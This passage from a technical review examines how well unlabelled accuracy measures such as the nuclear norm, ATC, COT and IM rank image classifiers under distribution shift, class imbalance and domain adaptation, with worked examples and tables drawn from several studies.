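A mistake in one study's nuclear norm code would not explain the drop, because COT and MaNo fall as well. Different expected class mixes for COT can't be the cause either, because ImageNet's source mix is already even. In the Torchvision pool, every method that also processes source examples did very well on ImageNet-V2, with a ρ of 0.996 for Agreement, 0.993 for ATC, 0.986 for COTT and 0.958 for DoC. The three measures in the table that use only the outputs on target images did badly.

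#### The range of models

Models are easier to rank when their accuracies differ a lot. A pool that includes both weak and strong vision-language models probably covers a wider range of accuracy than a pool of only ImageNet-trained networks. Very weak models also tend to be unsure as well as inaccurate. Both effects would raise the correlation between accuracy and almost any measure.

The range of models probably matters for CIFAR-10, where even ATC's ρ on CIFAR-10.2 is 0.992 in one study and 0.780 in the other. That test set has only 2,000 images. If exactly one of two equally good networks is right on 8% of the images, their measured accuracies will typically differ by about 0.6 percentage points by chance alone. Networks that differ only in their random seed may be no further apart than this, so their ranking by measured accuracy is partly noise that no measure could recover.

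The same argument doesn't work for ImageNet-V2. ATC put the Torchvision models in almost exactly the right order, so their accuracies must differ enough to rank.

#### Label smoothing

Training usually pushes a network towards assigning a probability of 1 to the correct class. Label smoothing lowers that target slightly and spreads the remainder over all the classes, which often improves accuracy but makes the network's predictions less confident. Torchvision offers older and newer weights for many architectures, and many of the newer ones were trained with label smoothing. A pool that mixes older and newer weights could therefore contain many pairs in which the more accurate network is less confident.

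Suppose model P, trained without label smoothing, classifies 72% of a target dataset correctly with an average confidence of 0.80. Model Q, trained with label smoothing, classifies 77% correctly with an average confidence of 0.60. If both have the even pattern of predictions for which the nuclear norm equals average confidence, P scores 0.80 and Q scores 0.60, so the less accurate model ranks first. COT gives the same two scores, and MaNo also ranks P first. ATC avoids this error because it sets a separate threshold for each model, and Q's threshold will be lower.

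This account fits the pattern well, but it is a conjecture. Yu and colleagues don't report which of their networks were trained with label smoothing or compare the measures by training recipe. TIMM also contains many networks trained with label smoothing, so for the account to hold, either the proportion of such networks would have to differ between the two pools, or something else would have to keep label smoothing from harming the nuclear norm's performance in the other study.

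The closest evidence comes from an experiment on PACS in which Yu and colleagues trained each pool of models with one of five methods. COT's ρ ranged from 0.498 with standard training to 0.804 with Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. The nuclear norm's ρ stayed between 0.719 and 0.769. The training method can therefore affect how well COT ranks models, but because no pool mixed methods, the experiment does not show how well either measure ranks models trained in different ways.

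#### Softmax temperature

A low temperature may have protected the nuclear norm from the effect of label smoothing. Deng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.4 in 2023, which removes probability spread thinly over many classes. With 1,000 classes, it would raise the top-class probabilities of both P and Q to almost 1 and nearly eliminate the gap created by label smoothing.

Neither 2025 study states a temperature for the nuclear norm, but Deng and colleagues may have sharpened the predictions for it and not for the other measures. The nuclear norm and COT should both be close to average confidence when the classes and predictions are fairly even. Their correlations on ImageNet-V2 are similar in the Torchvision pool, at 0.260 and 0.357, but in the other pool average confidence has a ρ of 0.709, COT 0.828 and the nuclear norm 0.939. Sharpening only the nuclear norm's predictions might produce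 this pattern. It would also fit Deng and colleagues' fixed-model results, where most of the nuclear norm figures stayed the same between 2023 and 2025 while those for confidence changed.

SoftmaxCorr gives some indirect support to both explanations. It is a cosine similarity, so it ignores overall scale, and probability spread thinly over hundreds of classes hardly affects it. P and Q would both score above 0.99. In the pool with vision-language models, SoftmaxCorr had a ρ of 0.921 on ImageNet-V2, far higher than that of average confidence and close to that of the nuclear norm. Yu and colleagues did not include SoftmaxCorr.

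The question should be easy to settle, since both libraries are public. Someone could compute the nuclear norm for the 109 Torchvision networks at several temperatures, and separately for those trained with and without label smoothing. If ρ on ImageNet-V2 rises from 0.26 to about 0.9 at a temperature of 0.4, the two studies would not disagree about the nuclear norm, because they would have tested different versions of it.

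### The advantage of knowing source accuracy

ATC also has information that the nuclear norm lacks. Because the share of source examples above its threshold equals source accuracy, its estimate is the same as

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{ATC} = \text{acc}_S - \left(\text{share above threshold}_S - \text{share above threshold}_T\right)$$

DoC has the same form but uses average confidence instead of the shares. Source accuracy differs between models, so it can affect the order in a ranking test, unlike in a fixed-model test. If the shift is mild, the estimated drops in accuracy may be small enough for source accuracy to determine most of the ranking.

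Tu and colleagues measured how far source accuracy goes by itself. They used nearly the same pools as the 2025 study by Deng and colleagues, with 173 ImageNet networks and 89 vision-language models. These are their correlations:

| Target data | Source accuracy alone | ATC | SoftmaxCorr |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.954 | 0.994 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.983 | 0.992 | 0.894 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.866 | 0.952 | 0.821 |
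| ObjectNet | 0.619 | 0.961 | 0.963 |
| ImageNet-S | 0.505 | 0.981 | 0.935 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.452 | 0.950 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10, heavy noise | 0.641 | 0.219 | 0.931 |
| Camelyon17 | -0.021 | -0.111 | 0.420 |

On ImageNet-V2, CIFAR-10.2 and CINIC-10, ignoring the target data and picking models by their accuracy on the original test set would have worked better than using the nuclear norm. ATC's advantage over the nuclear norm on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that confidence alone is better than confidence plus diversity.

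But source accuracy doesn't fully explain why ATC ranks models well. On sketches and renditions, source accuracy ranks this pool badly, because vision-language models often do better there than their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs would suggest. ATC still has a ρ of at least 0.95, so much of its ranking ability must come from how each model's confidence changes.

On the noisy CIFAR-10 images, ATC ranks models much worse than source accuracy alone does. Accounting for the change in confidence turned a mediocre ranking into an almost useless one, which is strong evidence that confidence was misleading there. On Camelyon17, source accuracy is no help in ranking the models. Tu and colleagues suspect that models with similar source accuracy rely on different misleading features, some of which fail at the new hospital. A user would want a measure of diversity for cases like these two.

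DoC may also show the advantage, since the two 2025 studies describe it differently. Deng and colleagues include source accuracy, as in the original definition, while Yu and colleagues describe only the difference between average confidence on target and source data. DoC has a ρ of 0.953 on ImageNet-R and 0.955 on ImageNet-S in Deng and colleagues' study, compared with 0.338 and 0.480 in Yu and colleagues' study. The pools also differ, so the missing term may not explain the whole gap, but DoC's low average in ODP-Bench is not a fair measure of the full method.

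### Giving every measure the same information

A fair comparison would let every measure use source accuracy. For the nuclear norm N, the simplest way is to copy DoC:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{acc}_S - \left(N_S - N_T\right)$$

Suppose model P is right on 76% of the source data, and its nuclear norm falls from 0.84 on source data to 0.80 on target data. Subtracting that drop of 0.04 from its source accuracy gives an estimated target accuracy of 72%. Model Q is right on 81% of the source data, and its nuclear norm falls from 0.64 to 0.60, so its estimate is 77%. The raw scores rank P first, but the corrected ones rank Q first, which is the right order. Real scores won't fall by exactly as much as accuracy does, so the correction might need a slope fitted on corrupted source images. Neither study tested a nuclear norm corrected in this way.

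COTT comes closest, because its threshold comes from labelled source data. The averages over the 26 ODP-Bench datasets can therefore be arranged by what each method uses:

| | No source examples | Threshold from labelled source data |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.38 (MaNo) | 0.73 (ATC) |
| Confidence and class mix | 0.50 (COT) | 0.76 (COTT) |

Using labelled source data raised the average by 0.26 to 0.35, and using the class mix raised it by 0.03 to 0.12. MaNo differs from ATC by more than the threshold, so the top row is only a rough comparison. Still, most of the difference between ATC and the nuclear norm in this benchmark seems to come from the source labels rather than the absence of diversity.

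A small average gain can also hide large gains on particular datasets. On Camelyon17, ρ was 0.668 for COTT and 0.296 for ATC, and on corrupted versions of Tiny ImageNet it was 0.839 for COTT and 0.617 for ATC. Of the 26 datasets, COTT trailed ATC by the most on TerraInc, where ρ was -0.062 for COTT and 0.370 for ATC. If labelled source data are available and the class proportions are unlikely to have changed much, COTT looks like a better choice than ATC for ranking models, and a much better one than the uncorrected nuclear norm.

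A complete test would also report source accuracy as a baseline, use the same temperature policy for every measure, and separate models by training recipe. Separating them matters less when the candidates share a recipe. For example, Tu and colleagues saved four CIFAR-10 networks every ten epochs during training and ranked each network's saved versions on CINIC-10. SoftmaxCorr had a ρ above 0.93 for all four networks. They did not report results for plain confidence on the same task, and it might do well too.

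### Choosing the best model

A measure can have a high ρ over a whole pool of models and still rank the top ones poorly, which is a problem for someone who will deploy only one. Yu and colleagues found this with ATC on one setting of NICO++, a set of photographs with different backgrounds. ρ was 0.952 over all the models, and 80% of the models that ATC placed in the top group belonged there, but within that group ρ was only 0.455.

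Deng and colleagues also report a weighted version of Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that gives more weight to the top-ranked models. On the ImageNet datasets, it was 0.916 for ATC and 0.901 for the nuclear norm. The nuclear norm scored slightly higher than ATC on CIFAR-10 (0.837 against 0.822) and much higher on the WILDS group (0.747 against 0.391). The pattern is much the same as with ρ, so the nuclear norm's advantage in that study does not come only from ranking the weaker models correctly.

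The size of the target dataset can limit any such choice. Tu and colleagues found that SoftmaxCorr had a ρ of 0.821 on all of CINIC-10, but only 0.596 on a random 1% of the images. With 5% of the images, ρ was 0.838.

Neither 2025 study reports how much accuracy a user would lose by deploying the highest-scoring model instead of the most accurate one. If the top ten models are within half a percentage point of each other, ranking them poorly has almost no effect on accuracy. But if one of them fails at the new hospital, ranking it first could matter more than the difference between 0.88 and 0.76.

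## What happens when the test classes are unbalanced?

Most of the datasets in these comparisons have equally common classes, which is rare in medical or wildlife data. If nine in ten patients are healthy, a classifier that labels every scan correctly will predict "healthy" for nine in ten of them, so a measure that rewards even predictions will wrongly give it a low score.

### A perfect classifier with a low score

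Suppose a classifier is always right and fully certain. Its predicted classes then have exactly the true proportions, and its nuclear norm is the sum of the square roots of those proportions, divided by the square root of the number of classes. For two classes split 90/10, this is (√0.9 + √0.1)/√2 = 0.894. COT, which lowers its accuracy estimate when the predictions don't match an expected class mix, does worse. If the expected mix is 50/50, COT has to assign 40% of the images a label that the classifier gives zero probability, so it estimates 60% accuracy when the true accuracy is 100%.

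| Share of images in the larger class | Nuclear norm | COT estimate with a 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 100% |
| 60% | 0.995 | 90% |
| 75% | 0.966 | 75% |
| 90% | 0.894 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.774 | 51% |

Average confidence is 100% in every row, which is correct.

The same arithmetic can also rank classifiers in the wrong order. On the 90/10 dataset, a second classifier could be just as certain but, for every 100 images, wrongly assign 40 from the larger class to the smaller one. Its predictions would split evenly, so the nuclear norm would be 1 and COT would estimate 100% accuracy, although only 60% of the predictions would be correct. IM would also rank it first, with a score of 0.693 compared with 0.325 for the perfect classifier.

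When a fixed model is tested on several datasets, the nuclear norm can rank them wrongly if their class proportions differ. At a hospital where half the patients are ill, a fully certain classifier that makes equally many errors in each direction scores 1 even if it is right on only 90% of scans. At a hospital with a 90/10 split, the same classifier could be right on every scan and score 0.894, so ranking by nuclear norm would wrongly suggest that it is less accurate at the second hospital.

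### A thousand classes

Researchers often create unbalanced test sets by exponential decay. Class j of k gets a size proportional to m^((j−1)/(k−1)), where m is the ratio of the smallest class to the largest. With m = 0.1, the largest class has ten times as many images as the smallest. When there are many classes, the sum in the nuclear norm is close to an integral, and the score of a perfect, fully certain classifier is

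$$\frac{2\,(1-\sqrt m)}{\sqrt{(1-m)\,\ln(1/m)}}$$

| m | Nuclear norm | COT estimate with an even mix | IM, as a share of its maximum for 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.999 | 97% | 99.97% |
| 0.6 | 0.997 | 94% | 99.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.991 | 89% | 99.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.974 | 81% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 73% | 97.2% |

Imbalance lowers the nuclear norm score by roughly (ln m)²/96. The drop is tiny for mild imbalance but grows quickly, from under 0.01 at m = 0.4 to 0.05 at m = 0.1. When predictions are evenly spread, the score can equal average confidence, so a drop of 0.05 would look like a five-point drop in confidence. COT drops by about |ln m|/8, so imbalance should affect it earlier and more.

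### The long-tailed ImageNet-C tests

Deng and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a ViT. They took the 19 corruptions of ImageNet-C at the second of five severities and made the class sizes unequal by exponential decay, with the imbalance parameter m set to 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They checked whether these unbalanced datasets stayed near the line fitted on balanced ones. The nuclear norm and IM did well when m was 0.4 or higher but became unreliable at 0.2 and below, where existing methods such as ATC were more stable.

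In 2025, Deng and colleagues repeated the test with eight measures. Average confidence and DoC stayed close to their lines at every level of imbalance. The four joint measures (the nuclear norm, IM, COT and SoftmaxCorr) again worked only at 0.4 and above. The two measures that capture only diversity, class entropy and class transport distance, did poorly throughout.

The calculation for a perfect classifier probably explains where the nuclear norm begins to fail, since the classifier's score hardly changes until m drops below 0.4. Neither study tested values of m between 0.2 and 0.4, so the failure could begin anywhere in that range. Both studies show the result only in plots, without an error in percentage points, so "reliable" here means that the points look close to the line.

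COT fits the explanation less well. For a classifier that is always right and fully confident, COT's estimate would be 11 points too low at m = 0.4, yet the 2025 study counts the method as reliable there. The penalty is probably smaller for a real ViT on corrupted images, because the model often has low confidence and COT first moves the images that add least to the penalty. Moving an image from a class with probability 0.45 to one with probability 0.40 adds only 0.05.

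The calculation also doesn't explain why class entropy failed at m = 0.8, where the imbalance would lower a perfect classifier's class entropy by only 0.002 nats. Even on balanced ImageNet-C, class entropy fit the ViT's accuracy less closely than the nuclear norm did, with an R² of 0.885 against 0.991. Class transport distance had an R² of 0.868. The datasets also differ less in accuracy at a single severity, so the same scatter around the line gives a lower R².

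For a fixed model, average confidence and DoC differ only by a constant, so their success is one result. That success may depend partly on the number of classes. Suppose a two-class model has a confidence of 0.9 on every image but is right on 95% of the first class and 60% of the second. Its accuracy is 77.5% on a balanced dataset and 91.5% on one where 90% of the images are from the first class, but its average confidence is 0.9 on both. With 1,000 classes, there are probably easy and hard ones among both the common and the rare, so these differences in accuracy largely cancel. They would not cancel in a test for one disease, which has only two classes.

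A tenfold difference between classes is also small for medical data. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives an introductory example in which one patient in a thousand has pneumonia. On that dataset, a perfect, fully confident classifier would have a nuclear norm of 0.73, barely above the 0.71 for a classifier that calls everyone healthy.

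### Wildlife cameras and hard photographs

Two datasets in the 2025 ranking tests, iWildCam and ImageNet-A, are unbalanced without thinning. iWildCam contains animal photographs, and ImageNet-A contains 7,500 difficult photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. Yu and colleagues used both in ODP-Bench. The table gives Spearman's ρ. The columns for 66 and 270 models show results from Deng and colleagues, and the other two show results from Yu and colleagues.

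| Measure | iWildCam, 66 models, macro F1 | iWildCam, 90 models, accuracy | ImageNet-A, 270 models, accuracy | ImageNet-A, 109 models, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.912 | – | 0.754 | – |
| DoC | 0.911 | 0.341 | 0.880 | 0.208 |
| MaNo | 0.931 | 0.023 | 0.781 | 0.209 |
| ATC | 0.835 | 0.669 | 0.828 | 0.503 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.876 | 0.103 | 0.839 | 0.135 |
| COT | 0.864 | 0.190 | 0.757 | 0.122 |
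| COTT | – | 0.618 | – | 0.530 |
| SoftmaxCorr | 0.619 | – | 0.964 | – |
| IM | -0.190 | – | 0.579 | – |
| Class transport distance | 0.827 | – | -0.211 | – |
| Class entropy | -0.415 | – | -0.554 | – |

The nuclear norm did reasonably well on both datasets, but DoC beat it on both, and average confidence beat it on iWildCam. IM failed on iWildCam, and SoftmaxCorr was mediocre there. These results support a weaker claim than Deng and colleagues' conclusion that the nuclear norm, COT and SoftmaxCorr stay strong on unbalanced data.

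The nuclear norm performed better than one might expect from the two-class example because all the models in a ranking test are evaluated on the same class mix. An uneven mix lowers the score of every good model by a similar amount. The ranking is wrong only if worse models spread their predictions more evenly than better ones do. Class entropy is especially prone to this error because a model that is unsure about everything has high class entropy, while an accurate model reproduces the uneven mix and so has lower class entropy.

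#### Accuracy or macro F1

The nuclear norm's ρ on iWildCam is 0.876 in one study and 0.103 in the other, but the studies ranked the models by different metrics. Deng and colleagues used macro F1, which weights all species equally, and Yu and colleagues used accuracy.

The choice between two models can favour the one with more diverse predictions. Suppose 90% of a dataset belongs to one class and 10% to another. One model always predicts the larger class with full certainty. A second model correctly identifies 80% of the smaller class but also assigns 15% of the larger class to it.

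| Model | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts the larger class | 90% | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Finds most of the smaller class | 84.5% | 0.71 | 0.95 |

The nuclear norm ranks the two models correctly by macro F1 but wrongly by accuracy. A conservationist looking for rare species would want the second model, so the 0.876 is still useful, but it isn't evidence that the nuclear norm predicts accuracy on unbalanced data.

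The metric can't explain the whole gap between the studies. MaNo ignores which class a model predicts, and its ρ fell even further, from 0.931 to 0.023. The pools of models probably matter too. Deng and colleagues varied the learning rate as well as the architecture, and a badly chosen learning rate can produce models that are inaccurate and low in confidence, which almost any measure would rank last. Reporting both metrics for the same pool of iWildCam models would separate the two explanations, but nobody has published that comparison.

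#### What went wrong on ImageNet-A

Both studies ranked models by accuracy on ImageNet-A, yet the nuclear norm's correlation fell from 0.839 in one to 0.135 in the other. It fell by a similar amount on ImageNet-V2, which is balanced, so the class mix is unlikely to be the main reason. Most models in the smaller pool also do badly on ImageNet-A, and Yu and colleagues argue that the order of the bad ones hardly matters. Among the 10% of models that MaNo rated highest, they found that MaNo's ρ was 0.927.

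SoftmaxCorr had the best result on ImageNet-A, at 0.964. It uses a vision-language model to estimate the expected class mix, so it can account for class imbalance. Its score was lower on iWildCam, possibly because the vision-language model was worse at telling 182 species apart in photos from automatic cameras, but the study doesn't report how accurate the estimated mix was for either dataset.

Class transport distance scored 0.827 on iWildCam but -0.211 on ImageNet-A. Deng and colleagues describe its reference both as the source label histogram and as an even mix of classes, which are the same for ImageNet but not for iWildCam. If they used the source histogram, that would explain why the measure worked on iWildCam while class entropy failed. COT's good result on iWildCam may then also have depended on the source mix.

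### Changing the divisor

The simplest repair leaves the nuclear norm alone and changes the number that divides it. In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Deng and colleagues propose a rectified nuclear norm that expects an even spread over only the k_head most common classes:

$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,\,k_{\text{head}})\cdot n}},\qquad k_{\text{head}} = k-(1-r_m)\cdot 80$$

Here r_m is the estimated size of the ten rarest classes divided by that of the ten most common. A smaller k_head makes the divisor smaller and the score higher. The change improved the nuclear norm's fit in a plot for the ViT on unbalanced ImageNet-C. Deng and colleagues call the change a starting point.

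The number 80 was chosen by hand for ImageNet and doesn't carry over to other datasets. With two classes split 90/10, it gives a k_head of about -69. The formula also has the wrong form, at least for a perfect classifier, whose score returns to exactly 1 only if k_head equals k times the square of the uncorrected score.

| m | k_head needed | k_head from the formula | Corrected score of a perfect classifier |
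|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 999 | 984 | 1.008 |
| 0.6 | 995 | 968 | 1.014 |
| 0.4 | 983 | 952 | 1.016 |
| 0.2 | 949 | 936 | 1.007 |
| 0.1 | 902 | 928 | 0.986 |

The formula corrects too much when the imbalance is mild, where the nuclear norm needed little correction, and too little when it is severe. A real classifier's predictions are less certain, so its best constant could be different.

Using a new divisor also doesn't change the ranking of models if they all get the same k_head, because it multiplies every score by the same number.

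COT and IM can use the class mix more fully, because they can compare the predictions for each class with the number expected there. For COT, this only means replacing the even reference. For IM, Deng and colleagues suggest changing one of its terms without giving a formula. One natural version, with expected proportions r, is

$$IM_r = -\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bar p_j\log\frac{\bar p_j}{r_j}-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(p_i)$$

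The first sum measures how far the average prediction is from the expected class mix, and is zero when they match. If the expected mix is even, the full score is ordinary IM minus the constant log k, so classifiers rank the same as before. A classifier that is always right and fully confident gets the highest possible score, zero, when the expected mix is uneven and correct.

### Estimating the class mix from the predictions

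All of these repairs need the class proportions of an unlabelled dataset. Deng and colleagues estimated them with black-box shift estimation (BBSE), which Lipton, Wang and Smola introduced in 2018. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. It flags about 0.1% of patients for months, then 5% in January.

BBSE is a form of the confusion matrix approach, which assumes label shift and so reuses the classifier's error rates from the source data. Suppose the classifier catches 60% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 0.04% of healthy patients. If r is the share of patients with pneumonia in January,

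$$0.6\,r+0.0004\,(1-r)=0.05$$

so r is 8.3%, well above the 5% that the classifier flags.

With k classes there are k such equations. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of class j that the classifier assigns to class i. If π holds the predicted proportions on the target data and r the true ones, then

$$\pi = C\,r\quad\Rightarrow\quad r=C^{-1}\pi$$

Labelled source data give C, and the unlabelled target data give π. The classifier may be biased, inaccurate or uncalibrated. Lipton and colleagues require only that P(x | y) stays the same, that every target class also occurs in the source data, and that C has an inverse. The inverse exists if no class's pattern of predictions is a mixture of the patterns for other classes. They prove that the estimate converges on the true proportions as both datasets grow. After submitting the paper, they found the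 same idea in epidemiology from 1966. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) equates BBSE with an earlier method called adjusted classify and count.

The estimate is least stable for classes that the classifier confuses. In the two-class case, BBSE divides by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. If these are 60% and 50%, a one-point error in the predicted share becomes a ten-point error in r. The bound in the 2018 paper grows in the same way as C gets closer to having no inverse. This could be a serious problem with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, many of which are similar breeds of dog.

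### The same evidence, read two ways

Lipton and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the predicted proportions change if and only if the true proportions change. BBSE therefore treats any change in the predicted proportions as a change in the mix of patients. A joint measure with a fixed reference treats the same change as a sign that the classifier is failing. Because of the identification problem, the predictions alone cannot show which interpretation is right.

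Using BBSE to repair a joint measure is therefore circular, because the repair works only if the shift is not the kind that joint measures were designed to detect. Under covariate shift, P(x | y) generally changes. The classifier in the earlier example catches 90% of pneumonia cases, wrongly flags 20% of healthy patients and is 83% accurate when 30% of patients are ill. Suppose a new scanner produces darker images, and the classifier now catches 70% of cases and flags 40% of healthy patients. If 30% of patients are still ill, its accuracy falls to 63% and it flags 49% of patients.

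BBSE uses the old error rates and puts the share of ill patients at (0.49 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 41%. If the classifier is fully certain of every prediction, the choice of reference has these effects:

| Expected share of ill patients | COT's accuracy estimate |
|---|---|
| 30% (the truth) | 81% |
| 41% (BBSE) | 92% |
| 50% (even mix) | 99% |

All three estimates are too high because COT misses confident errors that cancel out in the class totals. The BBSE reference is better than the even one here, but it still misses more than half of the mismatch that the true proportions would show. Computing accuracy directly from the old error rates and the BBSE proportions would give 84%, slightly higher than the accuracy on the source data.

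Corrupted ImageNet images violate the assumption in the same way, since a foggy photograph of a dog doesn't look like a clear one. The rectified nuclear norm was perhaps less vulnerable because it needs only a rough ratio between common and rare classes rather than 1,000 separate proportions.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Moreo measured how much the type of shift affects estimates of the class mix. To test label shift, Moreo drew samples with varying class proportions from ten tabular datasets and used four kinds of classifier. Probabilistic adjusted classify and count, which is like BBSE but uses the predicted probabilities, ranked 4.50 on average among 13 methods. Counting the predicted classes ranked 9.04 on average.

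To study covariate shift, Moreo trained language models to recognise positive reviews on one website, then tested them on data with a growing share of reviews from another, such as restaurant reviews for a model trained on film reviews. Simple counting now tended to beat the three standard label-shift estimators. Positive and negative reviews were equally common in all the datasets, so the estimators were largely correcting for a change in class proportions that had not happened. The methods that did best under one kind of shift were among the worst under the other, and Moreo concludes that users need to be fairly sure which kind they have.

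Newer estimators improve on older ones under label shift. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu, 2025) reports estimates up to 40% closer to the true class mix than earlier methods, measured by KL divergence, on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with long-tailed test classes. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* reports consistent gains over expectation-maximisation on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. Both papers evaluate the estimated class mix itself, and neither uses it in a joint measure to predict accuracy. In 2025, Deng and colleagues still listed joint measures with an estimated class mix as future work.

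The missing experiment would combine corruption with imbalance, as the long-tailed ImageNet-C tests do, and run COT with four reference class mixes: even, source, BBSE-estimated and true. The difference between the last two results would show how much error BBSE's broken assumption adds.

Until then, knowledge from outside the classifier is a safer source for the reference. A hospital may know from laboratory tests that between 5% and 20% of its patients have pneumonia. If a fully certain classifier flags 10% of them, COT estimates 95% accuracy if the true share is 5%, 100% if it is 10% and 90% if it is 20%. The hospital can then report a range of 90% to 100%, provided the classifier doesn't make confident errors that cancel out. If nobody can narrow down the class mix and it may be very uneven, average confidence or DoC is a better choice than any of the joint measures, judging by the long-tailed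 tests.

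## Do joint measures still work on models trained to raise them?

Researchers used IM and the nuclear norm to train classifiers before using either measure to estimate accuracy. A developer can adapt an X-ray classifier to a new hospital by training it to make more confident and more diverse predictions on the hospital's unlabelled scans. A high joint score afterwards may mean that the classifier has improved, or only that the training raised the score.

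### From training objective to accuracy score

In 1991, Bridle and colleagues used mutual information, the quantity IM is based on, to train classifiers without labels. Krause and colleagues developed the approach further in 2010. Shi and Sha applied it in 2012 to domain adaptation, which retrains a model on unlabelled target data, usually alongside the labelled source data. SHOT, which Liang, Hu and Feng introduced in 2020, uses IM to adapt a model without the source data. In the same year, Cui and colleagues proposed batch nuclear-norm maximisation (BNM), which raises the nuclear norm on small batches of target images.

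BNM trained models so well that Musgrave, Belongie and Lim tested whether the value of the nuclear norm could also indicate target accuracy (*Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, 2022). Deng and colleagues tested it on unadapted models a year later.

### Why minimising entropy can put every image in one class

A simpler way to adapt a model is to minimise the average entropy of its predictions. But this average is zero whenever every prediction is certain, even if the model puts every image in the same class.

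Training can reach that state easily. Take a model with two classes, and let z be the first class's logit minus the second's, so that the first class has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The entropy of the prediction changes with z at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p\,(1-p)$$

Minimising entropy therefore pushes each z further from zero, on whichever side it already lies. Suppose the model classifies four images correctly, with z = 1 for three of them and z = −1 for the fourth, and training can change only a bias added to every z. At first, three images push the bias up and one pushes it down with the same strength as each of the others, so the bias rises. Eventually the fourth image's z becomes positive, and all four images then push the bias up. Average entropy falls from 0.58 nats to zero, while accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

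IM falls from 0.08 to zero over the same path, so training on IM would not follow it to the end. The nuclear norm protects much less against this collapse. Its normalised value only falls from 0.710 to 0.707, because the gain in confidence almost makes up for the lost diversity. If training can change more than the bias, it can raise both measures by keeping the original 3–1 split and making every prediction fully confident, which would bring the nuclear norm to 0.97 and IM to 0.56.

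### Confident, diverse and wrong

Suppose the first two images in Matrix A belong to the first class and the other two to the second, so the model is right on all four. Swapping the two columns makes it wrong on all four:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\qquad A_{\text{swapped}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.9\\0.1&0.9\\0.9&0.1\\0.9&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

Average confidence, IM and the nuclear norm are the same for both matrices. IM doesn't change because entropy doesn't depend on the order of the classes. For the nuclear norm, write the swap as multiplication by a permutation matrix Π. Then

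$$(P\Pi)(P\Pi)^{\top}=P\,\Pi\Pi^{\top}P^{\top}=PP^{\top}$$

The singular values are the square roots of this product's largest eigenvalues, so they don't change. With ten classes, there are 3,628,800 ways to assign the class names to the columns, and all of them give the same score.

A complete swap is unlikely in a classifier that learned its classes from labels, but a model could also sort images by the wrong property. Suppose two scanners each produced half of a hospital's scans, and half of each scanner's patients are ill. A model that confidently sorts the scans by scanner instead of by disease would get the highest possible IM and nuclear norm but only 50% accuracy. Adaptation could produce this error because it rewards any clear division of the images into groups. Keeping labelled source data in the training objective helps preserve the original meaning of each class.

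COT can detect a swap if the classes are unbalanced. If 70% of images belong to the first of two classes and a fully confident model swaps them, only 30% of its predictions are for the first class. COT then estimates 60% accuracy. True accuracy is zero, but the estimate gives some warning.

### One million adapted models

Musgrave and colleagues tested whether such scores can be used to choose among adapted models on 31 tasks, such as adapting a classifier from photographs to sketches. For each of ten training algorithms, they drew 100 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and saved 20 versions of the model during each run. This gave a million saved models in all.

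They used a weighted version of Spearman's ρ that gives more weight to models with a high score or high accuracy. In their synthetic example, two sets of scores both have an ordinary ρ of 0.916, but one gives high scores to several inaccurate models. The weighted correlation is 0.67 for that set and 0.94 for the other. These are the average weighted correlations with target accuracy, with all ten algorithms pooled:

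| Tasks | Entropy | Nuclear norm | Accuracy on source validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 and Office-Home (18 tasks) | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| DomainNet126 (12 tasks) | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| MNIST to MNIST-M (handwritten digits on new backgrounds) | −0.39 | 0.55 | −0.04 |

The nuclear norm beat entropy on all three groups. The difference was most striking on MNIST-M for models trained with MCD, a method based on disagreement between classifiers. The weighted correlation was −0.88 for entropy and 0.87 for the nuclear norm. Confident collapse would produce this pattern, although Musgrave and colleagues don't report how the predictions were spread.

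Splitting the results by training algorithm shows whether the nuclear norm does worse on models trained to raise it. ClassAMI, another score from the same study, measures how well the predicted classes match groups of images with similar features.

| What training changes (algorithm) | Nuclear norm, Office tasks | Nuclear norm, DomainNet126 | ClassAMI, DomainNet126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the nuclear norm (BNM) | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
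| Raises IM (IM) | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Reduces confusion between classes (MCC) | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Fits the model's own predicted labels (ATDOC) | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Uses disagreement between classifiers (MCD) | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Brings source and target features closer (MMD) | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Penalises large singular values of features (BSP) | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Makes the two domains hard to tell apart (DANN) | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
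| Same, using predictions as well (CDAN) | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Same, with extra "bridge" layers (GVB) | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

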